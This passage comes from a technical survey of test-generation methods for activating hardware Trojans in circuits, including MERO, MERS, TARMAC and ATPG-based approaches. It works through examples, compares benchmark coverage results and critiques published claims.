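There is also a 37% chance of exactly one activation and a 26% chance of two or more. The average is one because repeated activations in some test sets offset the absence of any in others. A 95% chance of at least one activation requires an expected count of about three.

The formula applies to random vectors, but MERO alters each vector so that more of the rare nodes take their rare values, which should make coincidences more common than the formula predicts. Dependence between nodes can raise or lower the true number.

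### The algorithm on a small circuit

The inputs to MERO are a clean netlist, a list of rare nodes with their rare values, a large set of random vectors and the target N. Suppose a circuit has six inputs, x₁ to x₆, and three rare nodes:

- P = x₁ AND x₂
- Q = x₃ AND x₄
- R = x₅ AND x₆

Each node is 1 with probability 1/4, and 1 is its rare value. Let N be 2.

The program first simulates all the random vectors and sorts them by the number of rare values they produce. It then goes through the vectors in that order, flipping one input bit at a time. It keeps a flip if the number of rare values increases, and otherwise restores the bit. This number includes only nodes that haven't yet taken their rare value N times.

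The vector 110100 sets P to 1 and the other two nodes to 0. Flipping x₁ or x₂ would set P to 0, so the program undoes both changes. Flipping x₃ sets Q to 1, so the program keeps that change. Flipping x₄ would return Q to 0, so the program undoes it. Flipping x₅ or x₆ alone leaves R at 0 because the other input is still 0. The final vector is 111100.

The next vectors go through the same steps:

| Random vector | P, Q, R | After the flips | P, Q, R | Totals for P, Q, R |
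|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110100 | 1, 0, 0 | 111100 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 100011 | 0, 0, 1 | 110011 | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| 001010 | 0, 0, 0 | 001111 | 0, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 000100 | 0, 0, 0 | not needed | | |

A modified vector enters the test set if it raises the total of at least one node that is still below N. After the third vector, every node's total has reached N = 2, so the program stops.

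These three vectors activate every trigger that uses two of the nodes. None of them activates the trigger that uses all three, although the vector 111111 would. The formula gives S = 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.125 for that trigger, so a miss is likely.

Single flips failed here because R needs two changes at once. In the slides for their 2009 talk, Chakraborty and colleagues describe flipping one or two bits at a time. Flipping x₅ and x₆ together in 111100 would have produced 111111.

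### What the search costs

With V random vectors and m inputs, sorting takes V simulations and trying each one-bit flip takes up to V × m more. The circuit s15850 has 611 inputs under full scan, so 100,000 vectors require up to 61 million simulations. Trying every two-bit flip as well would require up to 18.6 billion more. Each simulation takes longer in a larger circuit, although recomputing only the gates that a flip affects can save time.

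The number of simulations in the bit-flipping algorithm is proportional to the number of starting vectors and the number of inputs. For a fixed number of starting vectors, the algorithm is therefore not exponential in the size of the design, although Jayasena and Mishra describe it that way. But a very rare value can require a huge number of starting vectors. If a value occurs in one of every million random vectors, 1,000 occurrences take a billion vectors on average. Flipping can reduce that number when a starting vector is one bit away from producing the value, but such a vector may not turn up.

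### Results on eight benchmark circuits

The 2009 experiment used eight circuits from the public benchmark collections ISCAS-85 and ISCAS-89, with N = 1,000 and θ = 0.2. Chakraborty and colleagues generated MERO test sets from 100,000 random vectors and compared those sets with 100,000 random vectors on the same samples of Trojans.

With two trigger nodes, MERO had little room to improve trigger coverage. The average rose from 98.84% to 99.39%, while Trojan coverage rose from 88.15% to 93.99%. Four-node triggers separated the methods more clearly:

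| Circuit | Trigger coverage, random | Trigger coverage, MERO | Trojan coverage, random | Trojan coverage, MERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 92.56% | 99.90% | 30.32% | 90.17% |
| c3540 | 90.46% | 87.34% | 69.48% | 64.88% |
| c5315 | 98.08% | 99.06% | 79.24% | 78.83% |
| c6288 | 99.91% | 92.50% | 97.81% | 89.88% |
| c7552 | 91.83% | 95.01% | 83.45% | 84.47% |
| s13207 | 88.89% | 94.44% | 83.33% | 88.89% |
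| s15850 | 48.10% | 79.75% | 37.98% | 68.35% |
| s35932 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 96.80% | 96.80% |
| Average | 88.73% | 93.50% | 72.30% | 82.78% |

Two circuits, c2670 and s15850, account for all of MERO's gain over random vectors in average Trojan coverage. On the other six circuits, average coverage was 85.0% for random vectors and 84.0% for MERO.

The reduction in test length was much larger and more consistent. MERO's sets had between 5,014 and 32,775 vectors and averaged 14,534, 85% fewer than 100,000. At 100,000 vectors per second, this cuts the test from one second to about 0.15 seconds per chip. Shorter sets also use less tester memory.

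The size of that saving depends on the baseline of 100,000 random vectors. On s35932, where random vectors activated every sampled trigger, a much shorter random set might have been enough. The experiment did not compare MERO with random sets of the same length, so it doesn't show how many random vectors would match MERO on each circuit.

On a 2 GHz workstation with 2 GB of memory, run times ranged from 2.6 hours for c3540 to almost 45 hours for c7552 and averaged 13.5 hours. These times include checking the sampled Trojans with the ATPG tool and calculating coverage. A tester would run MERO once per design, not once per chip, so hours of computation can be worthwhile if they shorten the test applied to every chip.

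On c2670 and c3540, coverage rose with N up to about 200 and then stayed nearly constant while the test set kept growing, so choosing N = 1,000 added little coverage. Pomeranz's *On the saturation of n-detection test sets with increased n* describes a similar leveling off in N-detect sets for defects. The formula predicts nearly complete trigger coverage at N = 1,000 for independent nodes at θ = 0.2, but c3540 reached only 87.34%. Its uncovered triggers probably include nodes that are much rarer than the threshold or whose rare values seldom occur together.

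MERO's rule for accepting a flip ignores whether an error could reach an output. On the small circuit c432, Chakraborty and colleagues tried adding the number of observable nodes to the count of rare values. This improved Trojan coverage by 6.5% with almost no loss of trigger coverage. Adding five observation points to the circuit instead improved Trojan coverage by about 4%.

### Trojans that count

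Repeated excitation should work well against a Trojan that counts occurrences of its trigger condition. For two independent nodes at θ = 0.2 and N = 1,000, the formula gives an average of 200 activations, more than enough to bring a 32-state counter to its final state.

The researchers tested this on the three circuits with flip-flops, using two-node conditions and counters of up to 32 states. At 32 states, average trigger coverage was 82.32% for random vectors and 92.57% for MERO. Trojan coverage was 78.17% for random vectors and 87.70% for MERO.

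Nearly all of the difference came from s15850, where MERO's trigger coverage fell from 95.91% without a counter to 79.80% with 32 states, while random vectors' coverage fell to 48.59%. On s13207, random vectors did slightly better at 32 states, with 98.38% against MERO's 97.92%, and on s35932 both methods activated everything. MERO may do worse against counters that reset, because its selection rule does not depend on the order of the vectors.

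### Rare values that MERO never produces

In practice, MERO stops when every rare node reaches N or when the program runs out of starting vectors, so some nodes may fall short of N. The description of MERO includes only the first condition.

Lyu and Mishra counted how often each rare node took its rare value in MERO's test sets. With N = 1,000 and 100,000 starting vectors, most of the benchmark circuits had some extremely rare nodes that almost never took their rare values, while less rare nodes took theirs far more than 1,000 times. A small processor had the same problem even with a million starting vectors. Jayasena and Mishra found rare nodes that never took their rare values in a module for elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key encryption. If an attacker includes even one such node in the trigger, the tests never activate the Trojan, however often the other nodes take their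 rare values.

The rule for keeping flips contributes to this because it gives a value that almost never occurs the same weight as one that occurs in 10% of vectors. If a flip gains the rarer value but loses the more common one, the total stays the same and the program rejects the flip.

### Wider and rarer triggers

Lyu and Mishra also tested MERO on eight-node triggers. They used a threshold of 0.1 for the ISCAS circuits and 0.005 for two larger designs, a memory controller and a processor, and sampled 1,000 possible triggers per design. The random sets contained 100,000 vectors for the ISCAS circuits and a million for the larger designs.

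| Design | Rare nodes | Vectors in MERO's set | Trigger coverage, random | Trigger coverage, MERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 43 | 6,820 | 0.3% | 38.2% |
| c5315 | 164 | 9,232 | 1.1% | 50.6% |
| c6288 | 169 | 5,044 | 18.9% | 76.6% |
| c7552 | 278 | 14,914 | 0% | 5.6% |
| s13207 | 604 | 44,534 | 0% | 1.9% |
| s15850 | 649 | 39,101 | 0% | 3% |
| s35932 | 1,152 | 4,047 | 100% | 100% |
| Memory controller | 1,306 | 28,542 | 0% | 0% |
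| Processor | 906 | 25,042 | 0% | 0.2% |

Every rare node in c5315 had taken its rare value at least 1,000 times, yet MERO activated only half of the triggers. Lyu and Mishra conclude that N = 1,000 is too low even for such a small circuit. That is true for eight-node triggers at θ = 0.1, and it is consistent with the 99.06% in the 2009 experiment, which used four-node triggers at θ = 0.2. In a separate test on c2670, MERO's coverage was good for four-node triggers but below 5% for sixteen-node ones.

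On the three smallest circuits, MERO's advantage over random vectors is much greater with eight-node triggers than with four-node triggers, and far greater than the formula predicts. For eight independent nodes at θ = 0.1, the formula predicts that N = 1,000 will activate about one trigger in 10,000, but MERO activates half.

The number of rare values that the flips bring together in one vector may be part of the explanation. A vector that sets 50 of the 164 rare nodes in c5315 to their rare values activates 537 million eight-node triggers, about one in 20,000 of all sets of eight. If 9,232 such vectors each activated an independent selection, they would together activate about 37% of the sets. This is only an illustration, because MERO's vectors normally produce fewer than 50 rare values, according to Lyu and Mishra. But it suggests that the number of rare values in each vector matters at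 least as much as the number of times each node is excited.

It also helps explain the poor results on the larger designs. If a design has 1,000 rare nodes, a vector that produces 50 of the rare values activates only about one in 45 billion of the possible sets of eight rare values.

### The failure on large designs

Jayasena and Mishra ran MERO on designs of increasing size. They enlarged an AES circuit by unrolling it (copying its logic once for each clock cycle) and also used eight processor cores with between 3,806 and 497,843 signals. In both series, MERO failed on designs with more than about 100,000 signals. They attribute this to having to check many rare nodes after every flip.

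This limit applies to one adapted implementation on one server with 64 GB of memory, and a more efficient simulator might raise it. Jayasena and Mishra also used designs without scan chains, whose internal nodes are harder to control. Even so, 100,000 signals is small compared with the industrial netlists of several million nodes that other researchers have studied. On the smaller ISCAS circuits, Jayasena and Mishra's coverage figures for MERO are far below those from 2009.

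### Raising N or adding starting vectors

A higher N helps when every node has already reached the target but the right combinations haven't occurred. On c5315, 50.6% coverage corresponds to an average of about 0.7 activations per trigger if all triggers are equally likely. Reaching 95% coverage would require an average of three, and so a test set about 4.3 times as long. This estimate is optimistic because real triggers differ in difficulty, and those not yet activated are likely to be the harder half.

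Raising N does nothing for a node that never takes its rare value, because the program has already used all its starting vectors without reaching the old target. The tester needs more starting vectors, but their benefit soon diminishes. On c2670, c7552 and s13207, Lyu and Mishra found that the share of rare nodes excited 1,000 times rose rapidly at first and then very slowly as they increased the number of vectors towards 200,000. They expect large designs to need billions of vectors. With a billion vectors and 611 inputs, the program would have to simulate up to 611 billion flips.

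ATPG can fix this weakness because it computes an input that produces a rare value instead of relying on chance to find one. For each rare node, Jayasena and Mishra's ND-ATPG requests a test for the corresponding stuck-at fault. It then adds a constraint that fixes one input bit at the opposite of its value in the previous vector, and requests another test. It repeats this step with new constraints until it has N vectors for the node.

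ND-ATPG reached N = 1,000 for every rare node in the elliptic-curve module, where MERO had left some nodes with zero excitations. It also ran on the processor with 497,843 signals. Its average Trojan coverage was 94.2% on seven ISCAS circuits, with θ = 0.2 and triggers of one to six nodes.

Computing the vectors this way removes the dependence on lucky starting vectors, but it doesn't remove the factor $p_2p_3\cdots p_q$ from the formula. It could even make that part worse, because changing one input bit between requests doesn't ensure that the other inputs vary much. If they stay nearly the same, the other trigger nodes may too, and then 1,000 excitations of one node will test far fewer than 1,000 different combinations. Methods such as Lyu and Mishra's TARMAC solve for many rare values together instead of relying on coincidence.

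### MERS: making rare nodes switch

A partly activated trigger still draws current when its gates switch, so a tester who measures power doesn't need to activate the whole trigger. In 2016, Huang, Bhunia and Mishra adapted MERO for power measurement in *MERS* (multiple excitation of rare switching).

MERO counts how often a node has its rare value, while MERS counts how often the node switches from its common value to its rare one, which depends on two successive vectors. If ten vectors in a row give a node its rare value, MERO counts ten excitations but MERS counts one switch. Like MERO, MERS starts from sorted random vectors and flips one bit at a time. It simulates each candidate together with the vector before it and keeps a flip if more rare nodes switch.

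Extra switching in the Trojan isn't enough, because the rest of the circuit also draws current. Huang and colleagues therefore use the ratio

$$\text{relative switching} = \frac{\text{extra switching caused by the Trojan}}{\text{total switching in the clean circuit}}$$

They define sensitivity as the highest value of this ratio anywhere in the test set, since one clear measurement could reveal the Trojan.

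On eight ISCAS circuits, MERS raised the highest extra switching by 31% on average compared with 10,000 random vectors. These tests used N = 1,000, θ = 0.1 and 1,000 sampled eight-node Trojans per circuit. But MERS also made the rest of the circuit more active. On c2670, average total switching rose by 25%. As a result, sensitivity improved by only 19% over random vectors and was 12% lower than with MERO.

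Reordering the vectors solved most of this problem. One version always chooses the remaining vector that differs from the current one in the fewest bits, so that less of the circuit switches. Another simulates every remaining vector and chooses the one with the highest score, which is five times the number of rare switches minus the total number of switches.

| Test set | Sensitivity compared with random vectors | Sensitivity compared with MERO |
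|---|---|---|
| MERS, original order | +19% | −12% |
| MERS, fewest differing bits | +108% | +41% |
| MERS, simulated score | +97% | +38% |

One circuit, c3540, raises the averages a lot. The simpler reordering increased sensitivity there by 349% over random vectors, while the median improvement across the eight circuits was 53%. The simpler method is also much faster. It took 0.3 seconds to 12 minutes per circuit, while the simulated score took 47 minutes to almost 18 hours.

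The gain over MERO comes from the new order, since MERS in its original order did worse. Huang and colleagues did not report results for a reordered MERO set, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires counting switches.

All of these results come from counting signal changes in a simulation, not from measuring current. On s15850, the simpler reordering raised average sensitivity from 0.59% to 0.92% of total switching. A tester would still have to distinguish a difference of less than 1% from measurement noise and normal variation between chips.

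In *Scalable Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis*, Huang, Bhunia and Mishra divide the circuit into regions and generate vectors for each one separately, to keep the signal from disappearing in larger designs. They hold the flip-flops outside the region under test at 0 to reduce background switching. They tested this on an AES circuit with 15,086 nodes and a processor with 18,123, using 15 random Trojans in each. MERS without partitioning improved average sensitivity over random vectors by 5% on AES and 37% on the processor. Partitioning raised sensitivity to 2.6 times that of random vectors on AES and about 11 times on the processor.

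Partitioning, with the regions processed in parallel, also cut the time to generate and reorder the vectors from seven days to four for AES and from nine to three for the processor. For these two designs, Huang and colleagues assumed an enhanced scan chain, which has twice as many flip-flops so that it can hold both vectors of a pair. The tester can then choose every flip-flop's value before and after the change. The method can also use ordinary scan chains, but on three ISCAS circuits these gave much more background switching and much lower sensitivity.

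## Solving for combinations of rare values

MERO counts each rare value separately and relies on chance to bring several together. A satisfiability solver can compute a vector that produces many rare values at once, as long as they don't conflict. Lyu and Mishra's *Automated Trigger Activation by Repeated Maximal Clique Sampling* (2020) presented TARMAC, which uses a solver in this way. Their 2021 journal paper added a proof about the number of vectors and a version that runs on many processor cores.

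### The satisfiability graph

TARMAC starts with a list of candidate nodes and the rare value of each. It then builds what Lyu and Mishra call the satisfiability graph, in which each candidate is a point and an edge joins two points if at least one input vector gives both nodes their rare values. A clique is a set of points with an edge between every two of them.

Their example is the earlier circuit with inputs x₁ to x₅ and four candidate nodes. A needs x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 0, B needs x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, C needs x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 0, and D needs x₅ = 0 and different values for x₃ and x₄. A solver gives these answers for the six pairs:

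| Pair | A vector that gives both rare values | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 01000 | yes |
| A and C | 01000 | yes |
| B and C | 01000 | yes |
| A and D | 01100 | yes |
| B and D | 11010 | yes |
| C and D | none exists | no |

The largest cliques in this graph are ABC and ABD. The vector 01000 gives A, B and C their rare values together, so an attacker could use all three as a trigger. No vector does this for A, B and D, even though each pair is compatible, so the solver has to check sets of three or more as a whole.

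A set of candidates is compatible if one vector gives all of them their rare values, and a compatible set is maximal if adding any other candidate would make it incompatible. The maximal compatible sets are ABC, AD and BD. The vectors 01000, 01100 and 11010 activate these sets, and therefore every trigger that an attacker could build from the four nodes.

### The shortest complete test set

Lyu and Mishra prove that, for any circuit, a test set with one vector for each maximal compatible group activates every possible trigger, and that no smaller set does.

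The set is complete because the nodes of any trigger that can occur form a compatible group. Adding other candidates one at a time, for as long as the group stays compatible, produces a maximal group that contains the whole trigger. The vector for that maximal group therefore activates the trigger.

No smaller set is enough, because each maximal group needs its own vector. If one vector activated two different maximal groups, it would give every node in both groups its rare value. The two together would then form a larger compatible group, so they could not both be maximal. The tester can't leave out any of these groups, because an attacker could use any of them as a trigger.

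The second half of the proof allows triggers of any width. A tester who is concerned only with narrow triggers may need fewer vectors. Suppose the maximal groups are ABC, ABD, ACE and BCF. Every pair in ABC also appears in one of the other three groups, so three vectors cover every two-node trigger. The vector for ABC is needed only for the trigger that uses A, B and C together.

The result also assumes that the list of candidates is complete. If a trigger uses a node or value outside the list, the vectors activate it only by chance. Adding candidates lengthens the test, and in the extreme case the list includes every circuit input at both 0 and 1. Each input vector then produces a different maximal group, so a complete test must apply every possible input. For the 128-bit comparison in AES-T700, which uses no rare nodes, this would mean trying all 2¹²⁸ plaintexts.

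TARMAC also assumes full scan and treats every flip-flop as a free input. With partial scan, a computed vector may require flip-flop values that the tester can't load.

Finally, the trigger has to be combinational. Liu and colleagues note that scan access lets a tester break a sequential trigger into a series of combinational ones. A complete test set has a vector for each step, but the tester must also apply those vectors in the right order. If the Trojan keeps its progress, applying the whole set k times completes a k-step trigger. If it starts over after any wrong vector, a two-step trigger could require any of the 625 million ordered pairs in a set of 25,000 vectors.

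The proof covers only activation. In the five-input circuit, A, B and C don't depend on x₅, so 01000 and 01001 both activate ABC. If the payload's error reaches an output only when x₅ = 1, 01000 activates the Trojan without exposing it.

### Too many groups to list

The shortest complete set can still be far too long to use. Imagine a circuit whose n candidate nodes come in threes. The three nodes in each trio conflict with one another but are compatible with all nodes in other trios. A maximal group then contains one node from each trio, which gives

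$$3 \times 3 \times \cdots \times 3 = 3^{n/3}$$

different groups. No graph with n points can have more maximal cliques than this. The bound is about seven million for the 43 rare nodes that Lyu and Mishra found in c2670, and about 10¹⁴⁴ for the 906 in their MIPS processor, a small design from a public collection.

The number of maximal compatible groups can be higher still, because of impossible cliques like ABD. Suppose a circuit has six candidates, and any three of them are compatible but no four are. Every pair is joined by an edge, so the graph has only one maximal clique, but there are 20 maximal compatible groups and each needs its own vector. According to Lyu and Mishra, finding the compatible groups inside a clique is difficult when the clique has more than about 20 nodes.

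### Sampling groups at random

TARMAC avoids the listing by building one group at a time:

1. Start with an empty group and treat every rare node on the list as a candidate.
2. Pick a candidate at random and check with the solver whether it is compatible with the whole group.
3. If it is, add it and discard the candidates that have no edge to it. If not, discard it.
4. When no candidates remain, have the solver compute a vector for the group.

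The program repeats this until it has as many vectors as the tester wants. In the five-input circuit, the order D, A, B, C produces the group AD, and the order A, B, D, C produces ABC. Of the 24 possible orders, 14 produce ABC, five produce AD and five produce BD. Ten samples would miss at least one of the three groups about 19% of the time, whereas a complete list needs exactly three vectors.

In large circuits, sampling works because the same trigger usually belongs to many groups. With 900 nodes, the earlier circuit of trios has 3³⁰⁰ maximal groups of 300 nodes each. A trigger with nodes from eight different trios is in one of every 3⁸ = 6,561 groups, so about 20,000 random groups give a 95% chance of activating it. TARMAC would need the same number of samples even if each rare value had a probability of one in a million, because the solver produces the values directly.

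A trigger with one node from every trio would be in only one group, so sampling would almost never find it. Lyu and Mishra describe the same contrast with groups of 200 and 20 nodes and an eight-node trigger. The smaller the groups are compared with the trigger, the fewer of them contain it. This matters less if attackers use few trigger nodes, as Lyu and Mishra expect.

TARMAC also avoids building the full graph in advance, which would take 409,965 checks for the 906 nodes in the processor. It begins with an edge between every pair and deletes one when it finds that two nodes conflict. Lyu and Mishra estimate that the correct graph emerges after about n²/2 samples for n nodes, since a given pair has a chance of about 2/n² of being the first two picks. But at that rate, n²/2 is the average wait for one pair, and about 37% of the wrong edges would remain after that many samples. Their run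 on the processor stopped after 25,042 samples, far fewer than the estimated 410,000 or so. The remaining wrong edges waste solver calls but don't produce wrong vectors, because the solver checks each new node against the whole group.

### How well TARMAC works

Lyu and Mishra varied the trigger width from 4 to 16 nodes. TARMAC activated all the sampled triggers on c2670 with fewer than 100 vectors, even at 16 nodes. Coverage stayed high on the MIPS processor, but wider triggers needed more vectors.

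The result on c2670 is less surprising because the circuit has only 43 rare nodes. In another experiment, a single TARMAC vector activated 51.4% of the eight-node triggers. A vector that sets 40 of the 43 nodes to their rare values would cover 53% of all eight-node sets and 24% of all sixteen-node sets. If most sets are possible triggers, a few dozen such vectors are enough for triggers of either size.

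The main experiment tested TARMAC on the same eight-node triggers that Lyu and Mishra used to test MERO. For each design, TARMAC generated as many vectors as MERO. The last column shows how many TARMAC vectors were enough to match MERO's coverage.

| Design | Trigger coverage, TARMAC | Time, MERO | Time, TARMAC | Vectors in MERO's set | TARMAC vectors for the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
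| c2670 | 100% | 21 min | 4 min | 6,820 | 1 |
| c5315 | 98.8% | 73 min | 11 min | 9,232 | 217 |
| c6288 | 95.0% | 10 min | 11 min | 5,044 | 284 |
| c7552 | 66.5% | 2.2 h | 36 min | 14,914 | 175 |
| s13207 | 94.4% | 4.2 h | 1.5 h | 44,534 | 5 |
| s15850 | 88.7% | 4.7 h | 3.1 h | 39,101 | 13 |
| s35932 | 100% | 13.8 h | 32 min | 4,047 | not tested |
| Memory controller | 98.6% | 24.9 h | 4.4 h | 28,542 | 1 |
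| MIPS processor | 95.6% | 76.1 h | 5.4 h | 25,042 | 1 |

TARMAC's average coverage was 93.1%, compared with 30.7% for MERO. The difference was greatest on the two largest designs, where MERO activated almost nothing. The last column is misleading for those designs because MERO's coverage was so low that a single vector was enough to match it. The reductions on c5315 and c6288, by factors of about 43 and 18, are more informative because MERO did reasonably well on those circuits.

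Each sample is independent of the others apart from the shared graph, so the work divides easily among processor cores. With 64 threads, the time for the MIPS processor fell from 5.4 hours to 6.5 minutes.

Lyu and Mishra also tested TARMAC on nine Trojans from Trust-Hub, in versions of s13207, s15850 and s35932. Using only the clean netlists, TARMAC activated eight of them. It activated all nine when they ran it on the infected netlists, so that the list of candidates could include the Trojan's own nodes.

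Gohil and colleagues later wrote their own parallel version of TARMAC and tested it on 100 four-node triggers per design. It activated all of them on the MIPS processor, c2670, c6288 and s35932, but only 79% on s15850, 73% on c7552 and 61% on c5315. The c5315 result is hard to reconcile with the 98.8% that Lyu and Mishra report for eight-node triggers with a similar number of vectors, because narrower triggers should be easier to activate. The gap is also much larger than the margin of error for 100 triggers, which is about ten percentage points. A difference in the programs or the choice of triggers seems a more likely cause than the random choice of groups, to which Gohil and colleagues say TARMAC is sensitive. Lyu and Mishra got similar coverage from their single-threaded and 64-thread runs, which sampled different groups.

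### Using commercial ATPG instead of a solver

TARMAC writes a logical expression for each rare node in terms of the circuit's inputs, and these expressions can become very large. Jayasena and Mishra instead run a commercial ATPG tool directly on the netlist. Their ND-ATPG method uses the tool to excite each rare node repeatedly, with N vectors per node. Their MC-ATPG method uses it to excite several rare nodes at once. MC-ATPG builds a satisfiability graph, lists its maximal cliques and requests a vector from the tool for each clique, starting with the largest.

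ND-ATPG generates new vectors by requiring one input bit to differ from the previous vector, which works only if another vector also produces the rare value. Jayasena and Mishra give the example of a branch of code that runs only when an eight-bit key equals 255. The first vector sets the key to 11111111, and requiring the first bit to be 0 leaves no key that satisfies the condition. A tester may be able to excite a value like this only once.

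They compared the methods on seven benchmark circuits, with a threshold of 0.2 and 1,000 sampled Trojans with triggers of one to six nodes:

| Circuit | TARMAC | ND-ATPG | MC-ATPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 87.8% | 91.6% | 100% |
| c5315 | 80.1% | 94.7% | 100% |
| c6288 | 76.7% | 100% | 100% |
| c7552 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% |
| s13207 | 71.3% | 93.1% | 100% |
| s15850 | 66.5% | 90.2% | 100% |
| s35932 | 80.4% | 89.7% | 100% |
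| Average | 72.8% | 94.2% | 100% |

The three circuits with flip-flops (names beginning with s) had no scan chains, although Lyu and Mishra developed TARMAC for circuits that have them. The other four have no flip-flops, so scan chains make no difference. The comparison also omits the number of vectors per method, although TARMAC's coverage depends directly on how many groups it samples. Jayasena and Mishra call the measure Trojan coverage and compare outputs in their procedure, but they also describe detected Trojans as activated triggers. If the figures count activation alone, the 100% for MC-ATPG doesn't show that every error reached an output.

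### Whether n queries can settle every pair

Jayasena and Mishra say that MC-ATPG needs n queries to build the graph for n rare nodes, while TARMAC needs n(n − 1)/2. For 130 nodes, that is 130 queries instead of 8,385. In each query, the ATPG tool holds one node at its rare value and tries to detect stuck-at faults at all the others. MC-ATPG then adds an edge between that node and every other node that took its rare value in the tool's output.

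Each query contains many separate searches, though. In the five-input circuit, the query for D has to determine whether D is compatible with each of A, B and C. The vector 01100 shows that A and D are compatible. No vector gives A, B and D their rare values together, so the tool needs a second vector, such as 11010, to find the edge between B and D. To rule out an edge between C and D, it has to prove that no vector gives both of them their rare values.

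One vector can confirm many edges, so a few vectors may be enough when most nodes are compatible. But a vector can't rule out an edge, because a node that lacks its rare value in one vector may have it in another. The rarest 130 nodes in c2670 formed an almost complete graph, whereas the rarest 130 in an AES design had at most about 20 edges each. In the AES graph, the tool would have to rule out about 7,000 of the 8,385 pairs.

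So n runs of the tool can settle every pair only if the tool finishes the search for every fault in each run. MC-ATPG saves time by preparing the netlist once and reusing earlier calculations. If running time depended only on the number of queries, MC-ATPG would build a graph of 130 nodes about 64 times faster than checking each pair separately. On the seven modules where Jayasena and Mishra could run both methods, it was 1.8 to 6.1 times faster than TARMAC.

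The tool also sets a time limit on each query. If a query times out, the tool adds no edge between the two nodes, as if they conflicted, so the test set can miss a real trigger that includes both.

Even a correct graph can contain impossible cliques. Jayasena and Mishra say that MC-ATPG generates no false cliques because it builds the complete graph, but the complete graph of the five-input circuit contains the false clique ABD. MC-ATPG would find a vector for ABC but not for ABD. Because the published procedure doesn't split failed cliques, it would then have no vector for AD or BD. This can't have happened often on the seven benchmark circuits if coverage there was 100%.

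### AES and RISC-V designs

For larger designs, Jayasena and Mishra limited the graph to the rarest 130 signals and used triggers of one to ten nodes. They tested AES, a circuit for digital signatures and two processors that implement RISC-V, an open instruction set. They also tested individual modules because TARMAC could not process the complete designs. This table shows some of the results:

| Design | Signals | Time, TARMAC | Coverage, TARMAC | Time for the graph, MC-ATPG | Total time, MC-ATPG | Coverage, MC-ATPG |
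|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES substitution module | 2,056 | 11.5 h | 82.1% | 0.7 h | 1.0 h | 100% |
| RISCY execution module | 3,723 | 1.4 h | 88.5% | 0.3 h | 0.5 h | 100% |
| RISCY decoder | 13,833 | 14.5 h | 67.9% | 1.9 h | 3.2 h | 74.5% |
| Complete AES | 90,956 | failed | | 62.8 h | 70.3 h | 91.2% |
| Complete signature circuit | 107,925 | failed | | 49.7 h | 83.1 h | 82.3% |
| Complete RISCY processor | 352,968 | failed | | 79.8 h | 129.3 h | 59.1% |
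| Complete RV-UE processor | 497,843 | failed | | 81.9 h | 150.9 h | 54.8% |

Listing the cliques took less than a minute for every design. Most of the time went into building the graph and computing the vectors. The graphs for the two complete processors took almost equally long to build, although RV-UE has 41% more signals than the other. This may be because the tool often reached its time limit, and Jayasena and Mishra say a higher limit can improve coverage.

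They attribute TARMAC's lower coverage to false cliques, which occur because it doesn't build the full graph first. Since TARMAC checks each group as a whole, wrong edges should slow it down but not make its vectors invalid. It would then produce fewer vectors in a fixed time, which could lower its coverage.

An attacker could use many more signals than these 130. At a threshold of 0.01, simulation found 24,545 apparently rare signals in RV-UE. An analysis of how data moves through the design showed that 5,064 of these have fixed values, which left 19,481 that could form part of a trigger, or about 190 million pairs. Building the graph for 130 signals took about 35 seconds per pair. At that rate, the full graph would take about 210 years on one server. If the time grew only with the number of queries, it would take 1.4 years, but this estimate is optimistic because each query would have about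 150 times as many targets. Splitting the work among many servers would shorten either time.

The number of pairs also helps explain an earlier result. Jayasena and Mishra found that rewriting a design to remove some of its rare nodes saved more time for TARMAC than for MERO. Removing 10% of the rare nodes also removes 19% of the pairs.

ND-ATPG doesn't need a graph, which makes it easier to apply to large designs, but it works much better with scan chains. On ten Trust-Hub versions of AES with Trojans in their code, it covered 44% of the rare branches on average without scan chains and took between 4 and 17 hours per design. With scan chains, it covered all of them in 2 to 11 seconds.

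The scan result assumes that the Trojan's own flip-flops are on the chain, which a competent attacker would avoid. Covering the rare branches may also not activate the Trojan. ND-ATPG reached 100% coverage on AES-T900 even without scan chains, but that Trojan activates only after 2¹²⁸ − 1 encryptions, so no test of practical length could have completed the count from its starting value.

### Concolic testing for sequences of inputs

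Finding a trigger that needs several inputs in a particular order requires searching across clock cycles. Concolic testing does this by alternating between simulation with concrete values and symbolic solving, which treats the inputs as unknowns. *Scalable Hardware Trojan Activation by Interleaving Concrete Simulation and Symbolic Execution*, by Ahmed, Farahmandi and colleagues, applies concolic testing to the code from which engineers synthesize the netlist.

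Suppose a Trojan activates when an eight-bit input is 7 in one clock cycle and 3 in the next. The program begins with random inputs, say 5 and 9. It simulates the design and records the condition at each branch of the code, including that the first input was not 7. It then reverses that condition, and the solver returns 7 and 9. The next simulation reaches the check on the second input. The program reverses the new condition while keeping the first input at 7, and the solver returns 7 and 3. The program has found the triggering sequence with two solver calls, whereas a random pair of inputs would match it once in 65,536 tries on average.

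Real designs have many branches, so the order the program explores them in matters. Ahmed and colleagues first simulate the design with random inputs for a million cycles and take every branch that never ran as a target. For each target, the program measures how many steps away from it the other branches are in the code and reverses the closest one first. The program follows only one path at a time, whereas a model checker considers all paths together.

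This approach activated AES-T500, the Trojan that needs four particular 128-bit inputs in order, in 11.7 seconds with 599 MB of memory. A model checker needed 67 seconds and 7.4 GB.

The Trojan was in the code, and its trigger was one of only five rare branches. A Trojan added at the foundry has no branch in the design company's code, so the tester would again have to choose which combinations of rare events to target.

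## Search guided by learning, and testing without a netlist

TARMAC picks its groups of rare nodes at random, and the result of one pick has little effect on the next. A feedback-guided search scores each vector or group it tries and uses the scores to decide what to try next. Researchers have built such searches with genetic algorithms and with reinforcement learning. These searches all start from a clean netlist, which the buyer of a finished processor doesn't have.

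### A genetic search backed by a solver

*Improved Test Pattern Generation for Hardware Trojan Detection using Genetic Algorithm* (Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2015) combined a genetic algorithm with a satisfiability solver. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of 200 test vectors, or 500 for circuits with flip-flops. In each generation it swaps segments between pairs of vectors, flips a few random bits and keeps the best results. In the small circuit that illustrated MERO, swapping the last two bits of 111100 and 110011 gives 111111, which produces the rare values at all three rare nodes, P, Q and R. MERO's one-bit flips failed to do this.

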